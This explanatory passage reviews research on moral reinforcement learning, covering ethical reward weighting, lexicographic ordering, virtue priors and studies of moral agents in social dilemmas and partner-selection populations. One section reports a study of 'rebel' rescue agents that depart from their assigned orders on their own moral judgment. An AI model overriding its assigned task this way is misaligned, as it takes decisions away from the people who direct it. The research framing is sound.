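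*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) states a weaker theorem than the 2022 paper. The 2022 theorem is that every Nash equilibrium is best-ethical with a slightly larger weight, while the 2023 theorem is only that at least one best-ethical equilibrium is dominant. This leaves open whether learners could settle on another equilibrium.

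The Deontological norm does not meet the dominance requirement in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After an opponent defects, the norm permits either move. Defecting is better against a constant defector, while cooperating is better against a copier because it restores mutual cooperation. No single norm-abiding policy is best against both, so the theorem does not apply to this agent. Virtue-kindness meets the requirement because constant cooperation is the only policy that earns its full moral reward. The guarantee therefore covers the norm that leaves an agent open to exploitation, but not the one that would let it defend itself. In more complicated games, a designer may not know whether the requirement holds, because there is no general test for dominant equilibria in Markov games.

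The 2023 paper applies the method to a richer game. Two agents collect apples on a small grid, and each needs a certain number to survive. If they reach an apple at the same time, the more efficient agent always gets it. The researchers added a donation box and ethical rewards based on beneficence, the value of doing good to others. For example, an agent violates a requirement if it takes donations when it already has plenty. Agents trained with the calculated weight learned when to donate and when to take, and both could survive despite their unequal abilities.

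Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also prove that multiplying either part of the ethical reward by a positive number does not change the target equilibrium, because the method adjusts the weight to compensate. A designer therefore does not need to know how many points of task reward a violation is worth, which avoids the scaling problem of the Virtue-mixed agent. This works because an ethical policy must earn the maximum on both parts. If avoiding a violation means giving up a praiseworthy act, such a policy may not exist.

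Weighted sums can also fail to select a reasonable compromise. Suppose the available policies have task and moral returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Neither extreme is at least as good as the middle policy on both counts, but no pair of weights selects the middle one. With equal weights of 0.5 it scores 4 and the extremes score 5, and with any other weights one of the extremes scores even higher. Deschamps and colleagues describe an aim that calls for this kind of compromise, in which a delivery truck must serve two clients and its success is the number of deliveries to whichever client gets fewer. A truck that always makes the same choice in the same state would serve only one client and score 0, so the truck has to take past deliveries into account. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid the problem because they want an extreme, the highest possible ethical return, and a large enough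 ethical weight can always select that.

### Lexicographic ordering

An agent with lexicographic objectives, like the strict version of the Pinocchio agent, puts its moral return first and uses the task return only to break ties. If its first objective is to avoid the Deontological penalty, it will not defect against a constant cooperator, however large the payoff.

Best-ethical policies follow the same order, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a lexicographic algorithm to compute them. They do not give the agents this algorithm, partly because a single reward is easier to learn from. They also assume that the designer of an environment cannot choose how other people's agents learn. An owner who cares only about reward does not have to install a lexicographic learner, but the owner's agent will still respond to a large enough weight on the ethical reward.

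In a fixed game, a large enough weight produces the same behavior as the ordering. If the payoffs later change, the ordering still works without correction, but the weight may be too small. A weight that is sufficient for a temptation payoff of 4 can fail at 10, and someone then has to notice and recalculate it.

Ranking the moral objective first has the drawback that the task counts only when moral returns are equal. With Virtue-kindness they never are, because every act of cooperation adds to the moral return, so the agent ignores its game reward. The Deontological norm works better. Both moves are morally equal after an opponent defects, so the agent chooses by game reward and learns to defect against a constant defector, as the shielded Selfish agent does. If the moral objective varied in fine degrees, as the joint payoff does in a large game, ties would be rare and the agent would abandon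 its task for a tiny moral gain. Ranking also leaves the case of the three promises unsolved, as the Pinocchio agent does.

Whether an unconditional priority is desirable depends on the moral aim. Alcaraz suggests that researchers often treat norms as something to comply with at all times, while ethics may allow a compromise between objectives. A fixed order suits constant compliance better than compromise. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the guarantee to several ranked values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. In their example, a vehicle behaves differently depending on how safety, comfort and its own achievement are ranked. The method produces behaviour that follows whatever ranking it is given, so people still have to make the moral decision of how to rank the values.

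### Pulling a policy towards a disposition

Policy regularisation leaves the reward alone and penalises the agent for straying from a model policy. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version called affinity-based reinforcement learning. The designer writes a "virtue prior", $\pi_0$, which gives the probability that a virtuous agent would take each action. The learner then maximises:

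$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of the prior, and λ controls how strongly the prior influences the agent. An agent trained this way is norm-following because $L$ depends on how the agent acts, not on payoffs.

Suppose the prior cooperates 90% of the time and the partner always cooperates. If the agent cooperates with probability $p$, it earns $4 - p$ per round on average, and for a single round the objective is:

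$$J = 4 - p - \lambda(p - 0.9)^2, \qquad p^* = 0.9 - \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

The best probability, $p^*$, is 0.8 when λ is 5. As λ increases, regularisation moves $p^*$ gradually towards 0.9 without reaching it, whereas a penalty on defection would have switched the agent from never cooperating to always cooperating at a threshold. In the original experiment, which used a role-playing environment inspired by the video game *Papers, Please*, agents similarly took the virtuous action more often as λ increased, and the frequency approached that in the prior.

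The temptation to defect still affects how often the agent cooperates. With a payoff of 10 for defecting, $p^*$ becomes $0.9 - 7/(2\lambda)$, which is 0.2 when λ is 5. The designer would have to raise λ to 35 to bring cooperation back to 80%. The λ needed for a given level of cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs, just as the size of a penalty does.

Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that the experiment used a single agent in a highly simplified setting and that the results are sensitive to λ and the prior. Writing a good prior is also hard in complex environments. They suggest varying λ during training and regularising only some of the actions, so that the agent can explore the rest freely.

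### The virtue critique

Their interest in regularisation follows from a wider criticism of both moral classes. They argue that rules have to be written in advance, so rules break down in ambiguous or changing situations. Rules may also secure compliance without giving the agent a lasting habit of good conduct. Rewards, in their view, compress several values into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and encourages agents to exploit flaws in the measure. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) raises a related concern about its own method, which uses rewards to teach agents to help whoever is worst off. Societies of these agents had higher welfare and less inequality than the baseline, but the paper recognises that a single scale allows implicit comparisons between outcomes, and suggests adding explicit safeguards against unethical outcomes.

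Both criticisms fit agents already discussed. The Deontological rule misses an opponent that alternates, and a fixed penalty fails when the temptation grows.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose treating ethics as a set of dispositions that persist when incentives or partners change. Agents would learn these dispositions partly by observing others, including imperfect examples such as human demonstrations. A separate reward for each virtue would keep conflicts visible, and regularisation would keep the policy close to the virtue prior. They also want researchers to draw on other traditions, for example by rewarding small, reversible interventions in the spirit of Daoist *wu-wei*.

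The paper reports no experiments, and its remedies share some of the faults it identifies. The regularised objective is again a single number, with λ setting the trade-off between reward and virtue. In the example above, an agent that keeps learning after the temptation rises to 10 cuts its cooperation from 80% to 20%, so its disposition to cooperate is hardly stable. Separate rewards keep the trade-offs visible, but someone still has to pick one policy to deploy, and Ghasemi and Crowley concede that the set of undominated policies does not determine which. They also ask whether all ethical guidance must eventually reduce to one reward, and say that this may be a structural limitation of standard reinforcement learning.

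Their most concrete design is an "orchestrator". A hard filter first removes actions that break non-negotiable rules. A learned router then chooses between a virtue policy and a utilitarian policy according to context, with a safe fallback. The filter is a familiar component, and most of the moral difficulty is in the router. If the router learns from long-term social cooperation, as they suggest, then it chooses the virtue policy based on outcomes, and the system is consequentialist at its highest level. Their proposal to test agents by swapping partners or reversing incentives is more useful, since a policy that merely happened to earn reward during training should then change.

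### Joining utility, norms and commitments

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) built and tested "rebel" agents, which may depart from their assigned task for moral reasons. These agents combine a filter with a calculation of utility. They plan rather than learn, but their design shows how the two kinds of consideration can fit together without a common scale.

A rescue vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid has orders to save one of five victims. It can carry two people, and each victim has a deadline of 45 time units. Entering a hazard zone violates a norm. When the vehicle passes within five cells of another victim, it may make a detour. The utility of a state $s$ is:

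$$U(s) = 100 \cdot \text{rescued} + 50 \cdot \text{carrying} - 100 \cdot \text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}$$

The Utilitarian rescuer makes the detour if the state after picking up the extra victim, $s'$, has a higher utility than the current one. The Utilitarian-Deontic rescuer also requires the detour to be permissible, and the Dutiful rescuer adds a check that it can still save the assigned victim in time:

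$$\text{Allowed} \;\land\; \text{CanStillSucceed} \;\land\; U(s') > U(s)$$

Utility therefore ranks only the options that pass the other two tests, so the rescuer cannot take a forbidden detour, however many extra rescues it would allow. An Amoral rescuer only follows orders, while a Deontic one also avoids hazards.

Each type faced the same 1,000 random scenarios. In one condition, entering a hazard cell took no longer than entering any other, so the norm brought no practical benefit:

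| Rescuer | Makes detours for others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81% |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 51% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81% |

The last three never violated the norm. The Dutiful rescuer saved 1.54 people per mission on average, compared with 1.36 for the Utilitarian-Deontic one, so protecting the assignment did not reduce the total. Because it avoided hazards, the Deontic rescuer lost 19% of the assigned victims that the Amoral one saved. In the other condition, where each hazard cell took six time units to cross instead of one, the Deontic rescuer saved 81% of assigned victims and the Amoral one 73%, because going around hazards was often faster.

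Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a dimension of moral behaviour separate from utility and norms. Their comparison supports this only partly. The Dutiful rescuer is limited to one detour per mission and the Utilitarian-Deontic rescuer is not, which could account for some of the difference between them. The Utilitarian rescuer is also short-sighted. It gains 50 points as soon as it picks someone up but counts only deaths that have happened by then, so it ignores an assigned victim who will die later because of the detour. A utilitarian that looked further ahead would count that death and might keep many of the same commitments without a special check.

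A learning agent could use the same structure, with the joint payoff as its reward and a norm as its filter. In the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma, the filter would not change the learned policy, since a Utilitarian agent learns to cooperate anyway. With a temptation payoff of 10, exploiting a cooperator would raise the agent's reward, and the filter would prevent it. The commitment check would be harder to transfer, because a learner would have to predict partners whose policies are still changing, whereas the rescue vehicle can calculate whether it will arrive in time because nothing else on the map acts.

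## What happens when two moral learners meet

The rescue vehicle's map doesn't change while it plans, but a learning agent's partner is usually learning too, and the pair can settle on behavior that one would not expect from either agent's reward. Tennant and colleagues (2023) studied six types of agent: Selfish, Utilitarian, Deontological, Virtue-equality, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-mixed. Each type played against every type, including its own, which gives 21 pairings in each of three games.

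### How the experiment worked

Each run consists of 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt. Both players are the tabular Q-learners described earlier, and their exploration rate falls linearly from 1 to 0 by the last round. The researchers ran every pairing 100 times with different random seeds and starting states.

For every pairing of agent types, they recorded both players' moves in the final round, when neither agent explores, and three totals for the whole run. The collective return adds up the Utilitarian reward over all rounds, and the equality return adds up the Virtue-equality reward. The minimum return adds up the lower of the two players' game rewards in each round. No agent learns from the minimum return.

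The totals include all the random play, so a pair that ends in perfect cooperation still scores well below the maximum. The table gives approximate expected totals for the Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming that each agent prefers the same move throughout and departs from it only to explore.

| Preferred moves | Collective | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 55,000 | 8,000 | 22,500 |
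| One defects, one cooperates | 50,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Both defect | 45,000 | 8,000 | 17,500 |
| Highest possible | 60,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The equality return is the same for two cooperators as for two defectors, so it needs to be read alongside the others. It also compares payoffs round by round, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would have an equality return of only 4,000, even though both would finish with 25,000 points.

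### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Selfish agents defected at the end of every run, whoever their partner was. The Utilitarian, Deontological, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-mixed agents never defected. They cooperated with one another in all 100 runs of each pairing, and Selfish agents exploited them in all 100.

Virtue-equality agents always ended in mutual defection with a Selfish partner, so they were not exploited. With each other, they ended in mutual defection in half the runs. They exploited the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs.

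This split in conduct groups the Utilitarian agent, which is consequentialist, with the two norm-following agents and separates it from the other consequentialist type. The experiment shows that conduct depends on which outcome a designer rewards, but it found no difference between an agent rewarded for the joint payoff and one that follows either norm.

The four cooperative types put up with exploitation because cooperating with a defector never earns them less moral reward than defecting would.

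Mixing in some concern for equality did not help. At equal weights, the Virtue-mixed agent was practically indistinguishable from Virtue-kindness. Tennant and colleagues report that it defended itself only when the weight on equality exceeded 0.8. But they tested weights in steps of 0.2, so the only weight above 0.8 was 1, which removes kindness from the reward.

### Unfinished learning

When a Virtue-equality agent exploits a cooperator, it receives a moral reward of 0.4 instead of 1, so it does badly by its own standard. To find out why this happens, the researchers examined the agent's last 20 moves against a Utilitarian partner. It was still alternating between cooperation and defection in 11% of runs and defecting constantly in another 9%. They concluded that its estimates had not settled within 10,000 rounds.

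The exploration schedule makes this likely. Suppose the partner prefers to cooperate from the start and defects only when exploring, which happens with probability ε/2. The Virtue-equality agent's gain from cooperating is then:

$$0.6\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

The difference is zero at the start, 0.3 halfway through and 0.6 at the end. By the time it is clear, the agent has almost stopped trying the move it rates lower. It makes that move about 625 times in the second half of the run and only about 25 times in the last 1,000 rounds, spread over four states. Each trial corrects 1% of the error in one estimate, so an agent that still wrongly prefers defection at that stage has little chance of correcting its mistake.

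The learning rate may have made matters worse. Tennant and colleagues chose the smallest rate they had tried because the rate made no difference to pairs of Selfish agents, but Selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a clear incentive from the first round.

The researchers then extended the runs to 50,000 rounds, with exploration again falling steadily to zero. Virtue-equality agents cooperated with Utilitarian, Deontological and Virtue-kindness partners in every run. The exploitation in the main results therefore resulted from short training.

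Two Virtue-equality agents probably end in mutual defection for another reason, which is that their reward is the same for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Further training cannot break that tie. The Virtue-equality agent also ended in mutual defection half the time against Tit for Tat, the copying strategy. The appendix describes the agent as fully cooperative after the longer training, but the captions there say this only for the three partners named above.

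The slow learning also explains why agents rewarded for equality produced less of it than agents with other moral rewards. In a symmetric game, two players who both cooperate receive equal payoffs, so any reward that quickly leads agents to cooperate also produces equality. The Utilitarian and norm-based rewards do this, but agents with the equality reward learn to cooperate slowly, and every run that ends in exploitation leaves one player with 4 points and the other with 1.

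The equality reward does poorly with cooperative partners and comparatively well with a defector. Against a Selfish opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Virtue-equality agent and its opponent each end with 2 points, while the Utilitarian agent ends with 1 and its opponent with 4. Tennant and colleagues say that Virtue-equality did worse on equality than the other moral agents in all three games, which seems too broad.

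### How payoffs change conduct

Each agent had the same reward formula in all three games, so any change in its behavior between games comes from the payoffs and its partner's response to them. In the table, "cooperative types" are the four moral types that never defected, and the percentages refer to final rounds.

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
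| Two cooperative types | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation |
| Two Virtue-equality agents | 50% mutual defection | 40% mutual defection | 48% mutual defection |
| Two Selfish agents | 100% mutual defection | 21% mutual cooperation, at most 25% mutual defection | 36% mutual defection |
| Selfish and Virtue-equality | 100% mutual defection | 34% mutual cooperation | 45% mutual cooperation, 42% mutual defection |
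| Selfish and a cooperative type | Selfish exploits in 100% | Selfish exploits in 56–57% | Selfish exploits in at most 43% |

The cooperative types did the same thing everywhere, as expected from their reward formulas. The three figures for two Virtue-equality agents look different, but with 100 runs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so all three are compatible with an even split between two equally rewarded outcomes.

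Changing the payoffs affected Selfish agents most. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two Selfish agents mutually defected in no more than a quarter of runs, and one exploited the other in more than half. Exploitation is stable because the exploited player gets 2 points and would get only 1 by defecting too. Tennant and colleagues attribute the changes to the absence of fear or greed as a motive. They argue that Selfish agents can avoid mutual defection when fear is absent, and cooperate still more when greed is.

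Incomplete learning probably also affected these results. Against a partner that always cooperates, a Selfish agent earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, these payoffs are reversed. Selfish agents ended on the better move in about 57% of runs in both games, which is not much better than chance. On this reading, when Selfish agents cooperated in the Volunteer's Dilemma or exploited their partners in the Stag Hunt, it was largely because they had not learned the better move.

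The appendix supports this explanation. Against a fixed opponent that cooperated from the first round, Selfish agents learned to exploit it in the Volunteer's Dilemma and to cooperate with it in the Stag Hunt. A learning partner starts by choosing moves at random, and against random play each move earns an average of 3 in either game. The agent's estimate for one move then gets ahead by chance, so the agent plays that move more often. Because all its estimates are still rising from zero, the one it updates most rises fastest. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting earns a Selfish agent 1 point more from the start.

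Only the Virtue-equality pairings got the longer training. With 50,000 rounds, Selfish agents might well exploit cooperators more often in the Volunteer's Dilemma and less often in the Stag Hunt.

Comparing collective return between games also requires care. The paper ranks the Stag Hunt lowest, although a cooperating pair earns 10 points per round there, compared with 8 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The ranking makes sense only if each game's return is measured against the lowest and highest totals possible in that game, which is how the paper scales the colours in its charts.

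### Do Selfish learners have to defect?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Selfish agents also learned to defect against Tit for Tat in every run, although they would have received a higher return by always cooperating.

Other training conditions can lead Selfish learners to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that two Q-learners with the same one-round memory can learn "Pavlov", a policy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The proof assumes that the players share one table of estimates, explore little and start with high estimates for cooperation.

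The process has three stages:

1. Both players defect, and their estimate for defecting falls until it is below the untested estimate for cooperating. Because they share a table, they switch together.
2. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. During this stage, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls.
3. Once that estimate is below the one for continuing to cooperate, they keep cooperating.

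In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6, the pair did not learn to cooperate when exploration was as high as 20%. Even without exploration, the Pavlov policy can hold only if the future matters enough compared with the gain from one defection:

$$\gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

With the payoffs of the 2023 study, the right-hand side is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. With the payoffs of the 2024 population study, it is 0.5, so the agents' discount factor of 0.9 would have been enough in the 2023 set-up. Two Selfish agents in the 2023 game could still have used "grim trigger", which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Under that policy, a player who keeps cooperating gets a return of 30, while one who defects gets 22. But Bertrand and colleagues also show that when both players act at random, constant defection is the only policy consistent with the players' estimates.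 Tennant and colleagues' agents start with random play, and their initial estimates of zero are pessimistic because every payoff is positive.

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports a similar experiment with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, which are the 2023 payoffs minus 4. Two tabular Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95 learned to cooperate, and the exploration rate strongly affected how long they took. Subtracting 4 doesn't change the dilemma, but if these agents also started with estimates of zero, it made those initial estimates optimistic instead of pessimistic.

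The mutual defection of Selfish pairs therefore depends on how the agents are trained. Selfish agents' exploitation of unconditional cooperators is a more robust result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested agent always earns more by defecting against a partner that never retaliates, so better learning would only make it defect more consistently.

### Limits and extensions

The design favours norm-following agents, because with only two actions a rule against defection is easy to state and obey. The agents also remember only one round, so they cannot distinguish a partner that has defected once from one that defects habitually. This rules out most forms of forgiveness or reputation.

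Two-player games can show that a norm leaves its follower open to exploitation, but they have no majority, so they cannot test the objection that consequentialism sacrifices a few people to benefit many. The study also has no agent whose norm is to punish defectors, so its results about exploitation apply to two lenient norms, not to norm-following in general.

Tennant and colleagues describe their main contribution as a methodological platform that other researchers can build on, and they published the code. For future work, they suggest punishing norms, rewards that mix selfish and moral aims, training on a sequence of tasks, larger societies and human opponents. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about the study's scope, but it leaves open how much of the Selfish agents' behavior would persist with longer training.

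Later studies have extended the design more than they have repeated it. Tennant and colleagues found in their 2024 work on mixed populations that some moral types steer Selfish agents towards cooperation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that the structure of the game also affects language models, which cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game. One possible reason is that the public goods game allows partial contributions, an option the 2023 agents did not have.

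Researchers have also tried combined moral rewards in richer environments. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a utility function that values both players' rewards and the equality between them:

$$u = \left(\alpha\, r_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The weight α measures selfishness. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ make unequal divisions less attractive. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, mutual cooperation in the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 3, mutual defection 2 and exploitation 1.6. These values remove the tie between mutual cooperation and mutual defection that left pairs of Virtue-equality agents defecting in half their runs, but the agent still has a reason to defect against a defector.

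Wei and colleagues applied the function to expected future returns in Cleanup and Harvest, the apple-gathering games described earlier. Their agents earned more reward collectively and shared it more equally than self-interested or inequity-averse learners. The altruistic part of the reward encouraged agents to contribute to the public good, and the fairness part encouraged them to reciprocate.

The agents in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* come closer to pursuing the payoff of the worse-off player, which no agent pursued in 2023. In one of the paper's two grid worlds, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent may harvest only its own allotment. In both, agents can learn to throw berries to others who need them. The paper compares these agents with learners that have no ethical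 reward, so it shows what concern for the worst-off adds to self-interest, but not how such agents would fare against partners that follow a fixed rule.

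## Mixed populations that choose their partners

An agent in a two-player experiment has to keep playing with the same partner, even one that exploits it in every round. In the 2024 population study by Tennant and colleagues, each agent chose whom to play with. A cooperative agent could therefore escape exploitation by avoiding defectors, but the Deontological agents learned to choose defectors as partners.

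### Nine populations

Each population has 16 agents, eight of a majority type and one of each of the other eight types. There are nine populations, one for each majority type. The researchers ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes. The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the harsher payoffs given earlier, in which an exploited player gets 0 and mutual defection earns each player 1.

Four of the nine types are pro-social (Utilitarian, Deontological, Virtue-equality and Virtue-kindness), four are their anti-social opposites, and one is Selfish. Two of the anti-social types, anti-Utilitarian and Virtue-Inequality, are consequentialist, and their reward formulas appeared earlier. The other two follow norms. A malicious Deontological agent receives a reward of 5 for defecting against a partner whose last move was cooperation, and a Virtue-Aggression agent receives 5 for any defection.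 Every population contains all four anti-social types, so even populations with a pro-social majority have some habitual defectors.

### One episode, step by step

Each agent has two deep Q-networks, one for choosing a partner and one for playing the game. An episode runs as follows:

1. Each agent sees the last move of the other 15. Its selection network estimates the value of choosing each of them, and the agent picks the highest, except that it picks at random 10% of the time. The chosen agent cannot refuse.
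2. The 16 resulting pairs each play one round. Each player's playing network sees only the partner's last move from before the episode. Players move at random 5% of the time.
3. Each player receives its game or moral reward, depending on its type. The agent that chose the partner also records this reward as the result of its choice.
4. All the agents update both networks. The selection network learns from the one game that the agent chose, and the playing network learns from every game the agent played, averaging the error across them. The agents then clear their memories, and their latest moves become the ones that others see in the next episode.

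Each episode has 16 games, and an agent plays two of them on average, one in which it chose its partner and one in which another agent chose it. Popular agents play many more. Tennant and colleagues write in a summary of the study that the agents learn to select and to play "from a single reward". A Deontological agent therefore evaluates potential partners by the same penalty that governs its moves.

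### How much the populations cooperated

Cooperation was highest in populations with a Utilitarian or Virtue-kindness majority, at around 70% by the end of training. With a Deontological majority, it dropped within the first 1,000 episodes and settled at about 60%. It was lower still with a Virtue-equality or Virtue-inequality majority, and lowest with an anti-Utilitarian one.

The 70% figure is about what the population's make-up alone would produce, so there is little sign here that the cooperative majority made other agents more cooperative. With a Utilitarian majority, ten of the 16 agents are Utilitarian, Deontological or Virtue-kindness agents, which all learn to cooperate almost always. The Virtue-equality and Virtue-Inequality agents cooperate part of the time. If each does so in half its games and the other four agents always defect, random pairing would give a cooperation rate of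 11/16, or 69%. The worse-off player in each game would receive about 1.5 on average, which is also what the researchers report.

The population with a Deontological majority also has ten reliable cooperators, so its lower cooperation rate must come from who plays whom. If all eight Deontological agents always chose a defector and the others chose at random, about 52% of moves would be cooperative. The reported 60% is roughly midway between this and the 69% expected from random pairing.

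With these payoffs, the equality score is 1 when both players cooperate or both defect, and 0 when one exploits the other, so the average score is the share of games without exploitation. This average was highest in populations with a Virtue-equality majority, but even there it never rose above 0.7, so one player exploited the other in at least 30% of games.

The types also learned at different speeds. Deontological agents cooperated almost from the start, while Virtue-kindness agents first went through an unstable period of defection. Utilitarian agents took longer than either norm-following type to reach high cooperation in the populations where they were the majority. Anti-Utilitarian agents learned to defect faster than Utilitarian agents learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues attribute this difference to the payoffs for defection, but the two types have equally strong incentives.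 For both, the better move always changes the joint payoff by 2 in the direction the agent's reward favours.

A more likely cause is the sign of the rewards. At this study's discount factor of 0.99, a Virtue-kindness agent that always cooperates has a return of 500, and a single defection reduces it to 495. The network has to detect this 1% difference while its estimates are still rising from near zero. A Deontological agent's best return is 0, so a penalty of 5 stands out. The Deontological and anti-Utilitarian agents, which learned quickly, receive only zero or negative rewards. The Utilitarian, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-Aggression agents receive only zero or positive rewards, and they learned more slowly or went through an early unstable phase. The difference in learning speed between consequentialist and norm-following agents may therefore have little to do with their moral class.

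### When Selfish agents cooperated

Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in most populations. Their cooperation fell to about 10% among Utilitarians in the second half of training, but stayed near 40% among Virtue-equality agents, the highest level in any population.

Tennant and colleagues note that the Virtue-equality agents in that population also cooperated about 40% of the time, and infer that this drove the Selfish agent to a similar level. But a fixed rate of cooperation could not have done so, because against a partner that cooperates 40% of the time regardless, cooperating earns 1.2 points on average and defecting earns 2.2. The Virtue-equality agents probably responded to what the Selfish agent did, since their moral reward is highest when they match their partner's move, and the partner's last move is the only information they have about the next one. If they cooperate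 with recent cooperators and defect against recent defectors, a Selfish agent earns 3 points per game by cooperating steadily and 1 by defecting steadily. Utilitarian agents cooperate in both cases, so they don't give a Selfish agent this reason to cooperate.

The researchers also suggest that Selfish agents cooperated a little in other populations because cooperators are chosen more often. But this incentive can have little effect on learning, because neither of an agent's networks receives the agent's own last move, which is its reputation. The update also values each game separately and then averages the errors, so playing more games doesn't raise the estimated value of cooperating.

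### Why Deontological agents choose defectors

In the population with a Deontological majority, the Deontological agents mostly chose the anti-Utilitarian and Virtue-Aggression agents as partners. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for defecting against a past cooperator. Agents see each potential partner's last move before choosing, and an agent that picks a past defector cannot incur the penalty in that game, whatever it does.

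A trained Deontological agent still defects by accident. It moves at random 5% of the time, and half of those moves are defections, so its expected moral reward from a game it has chosen is:

$$\text{Past cooperator:}\quad 0.025 \times (-5) = -0.125$$

$$\text{Past defector:}\quad 0$$

The difference is small but recurs in every episode, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it adds up to 12.5 points. Nothing offsets it, because the agent earns no moral reward for cooperating. The difference is much larger early in training, when an agent that defects half the time loses 2.5 points per game on average with past cooperators.

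This also explains which defectors the agents preferred. Anti-Utilitarian and Virtue-Aggression agents end up defecting in nearly every game, so their last move is almost always a defection. Selfish and malicious Deontological agents cooperate more often and are less reliably safe as partners.

The behaviour resembles the norm avoidance Alcaraz found in his taxi, which arranged its pick-up so the speeding ban would not apply. But the Deontological agent doesn't need to create an exception, because the population already contains partners its norm does not cover.

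The agents cooperated almost 100% of the time, whoever their partner was, so the defectors they chose could exploit them. The penalty does not explain this cooperation with defectors. As in the two-player study, the norm treats both moves equally against a partner that previously defected, and defecting would raise the agent's game payoff from 0 to 1. The agents possibly cooperated because the playing network uses the same weights for both kinds of partner, so penalties for defecting against cooperators may also lower the value it estimates for defecting against defectors. If so, the agents prefer defectors because of the reward but are exploited because of how the network generalises.

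### Who gains

If four of the eight Deontological agents choose the anti-Utilitarian agent in one episode, the other four choose the Virtue-Aggression agent, and every agent makes its usual move, each chosen agent earns 16 points from its four games. The Deontological agents earn nothing from the games they chose. Across the study, Deontological agents had the lowest game reward of any type. The anti-Utilitarian and Virtue-Aggression agents did especially well in the population where Deontological agents were the majority.

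The two exploiters receive very different moral rewards. In the example, the Virtue-Aggression agent receives 5 for each of its four defections, or 20 in total. The anti-Utilitarian agent receives −4 per game, because the joint payoff of exploitation is 4. Mutual defection would have given it a better reward, −2. When choosing a partner, the anti-Utilitarian agent avoids Deontological agents and tends to pick the Virtue-Aggression agent, but it cannot refuse the Deontological agents that choose it. In this population, it earns many game points but a low moral reward.

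The malicious Deontological agent also earned its highest moral reward there, because it had many past cooperators to exploit. When malicious Deontological agents were the majority, the lone Deontological and Virtue-kindness agents were among the most popular partners. The malicious agents sometimes cooperated. The researchers suggest that they did so to attract partners, but a simpler possible explanation is that either move against a past defector earns them a reward of 0.

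Tennant and colleagues call the Deontological agents' choices self-sabotaging. This is true of their game reward, but their moral reward was high, particularly when their own type was the majority. The agents succeeded by the standard their designers gave them. (The study scales each type's moral reward between that type's lowest and highest totals, so these figures show where a type does best and cannot rank one type against another. The totals also grow with the number of games played. This may be why the other pro-social types earned their highest moral rewards in populations with an anti-social majority, where a lone cooperator can be in demand.)

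Partner choices differed when most agents were Selfish. Selfish agents often chose Deontological and Virtue-kindness partners, as expected, but they also often chose Utilitarian and Virtue-Inequality ones. The researchers think this is because these last two types had learned to cooperate with defectors. Most other types did not avoid Selfish agents for defecting, and chose them about as often as they chose any other type.

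### Partner selection among selfish agents

The choice of defectors is surprising partly because partner selection had earlier produced cooperation without any moral reward. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, used nearly the same set-up, including the payoffs, the one-move memory, the exploration rates and the two networks. All their agents learned from the game reward alone. With random pairing, the agents soon defected and never learned to cooperate. With partner selection, the population went through four phases:

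1. The agents learned to defect, because their choice of partners was still uninformed.
2. From about episode 2,500, they had learned to find cooperators and mostly exploited them.
3. From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell as more agents learned Tit for Tat. Defectors could no longer tell an easy victim from a retaliator that had recently cooperated.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

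By episode 10,000, about 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. This is because a Selfish agent earns 3 points more from the game with a cooperator than with a defector, whether it plans to cooperate (3 instead of 0) or to defect (4 instead of 1). The Deontological penalty makes a past cooperator the less attractive partner. The two populations used the same selection mechanism but learned opposite preferences because their rewards differed.

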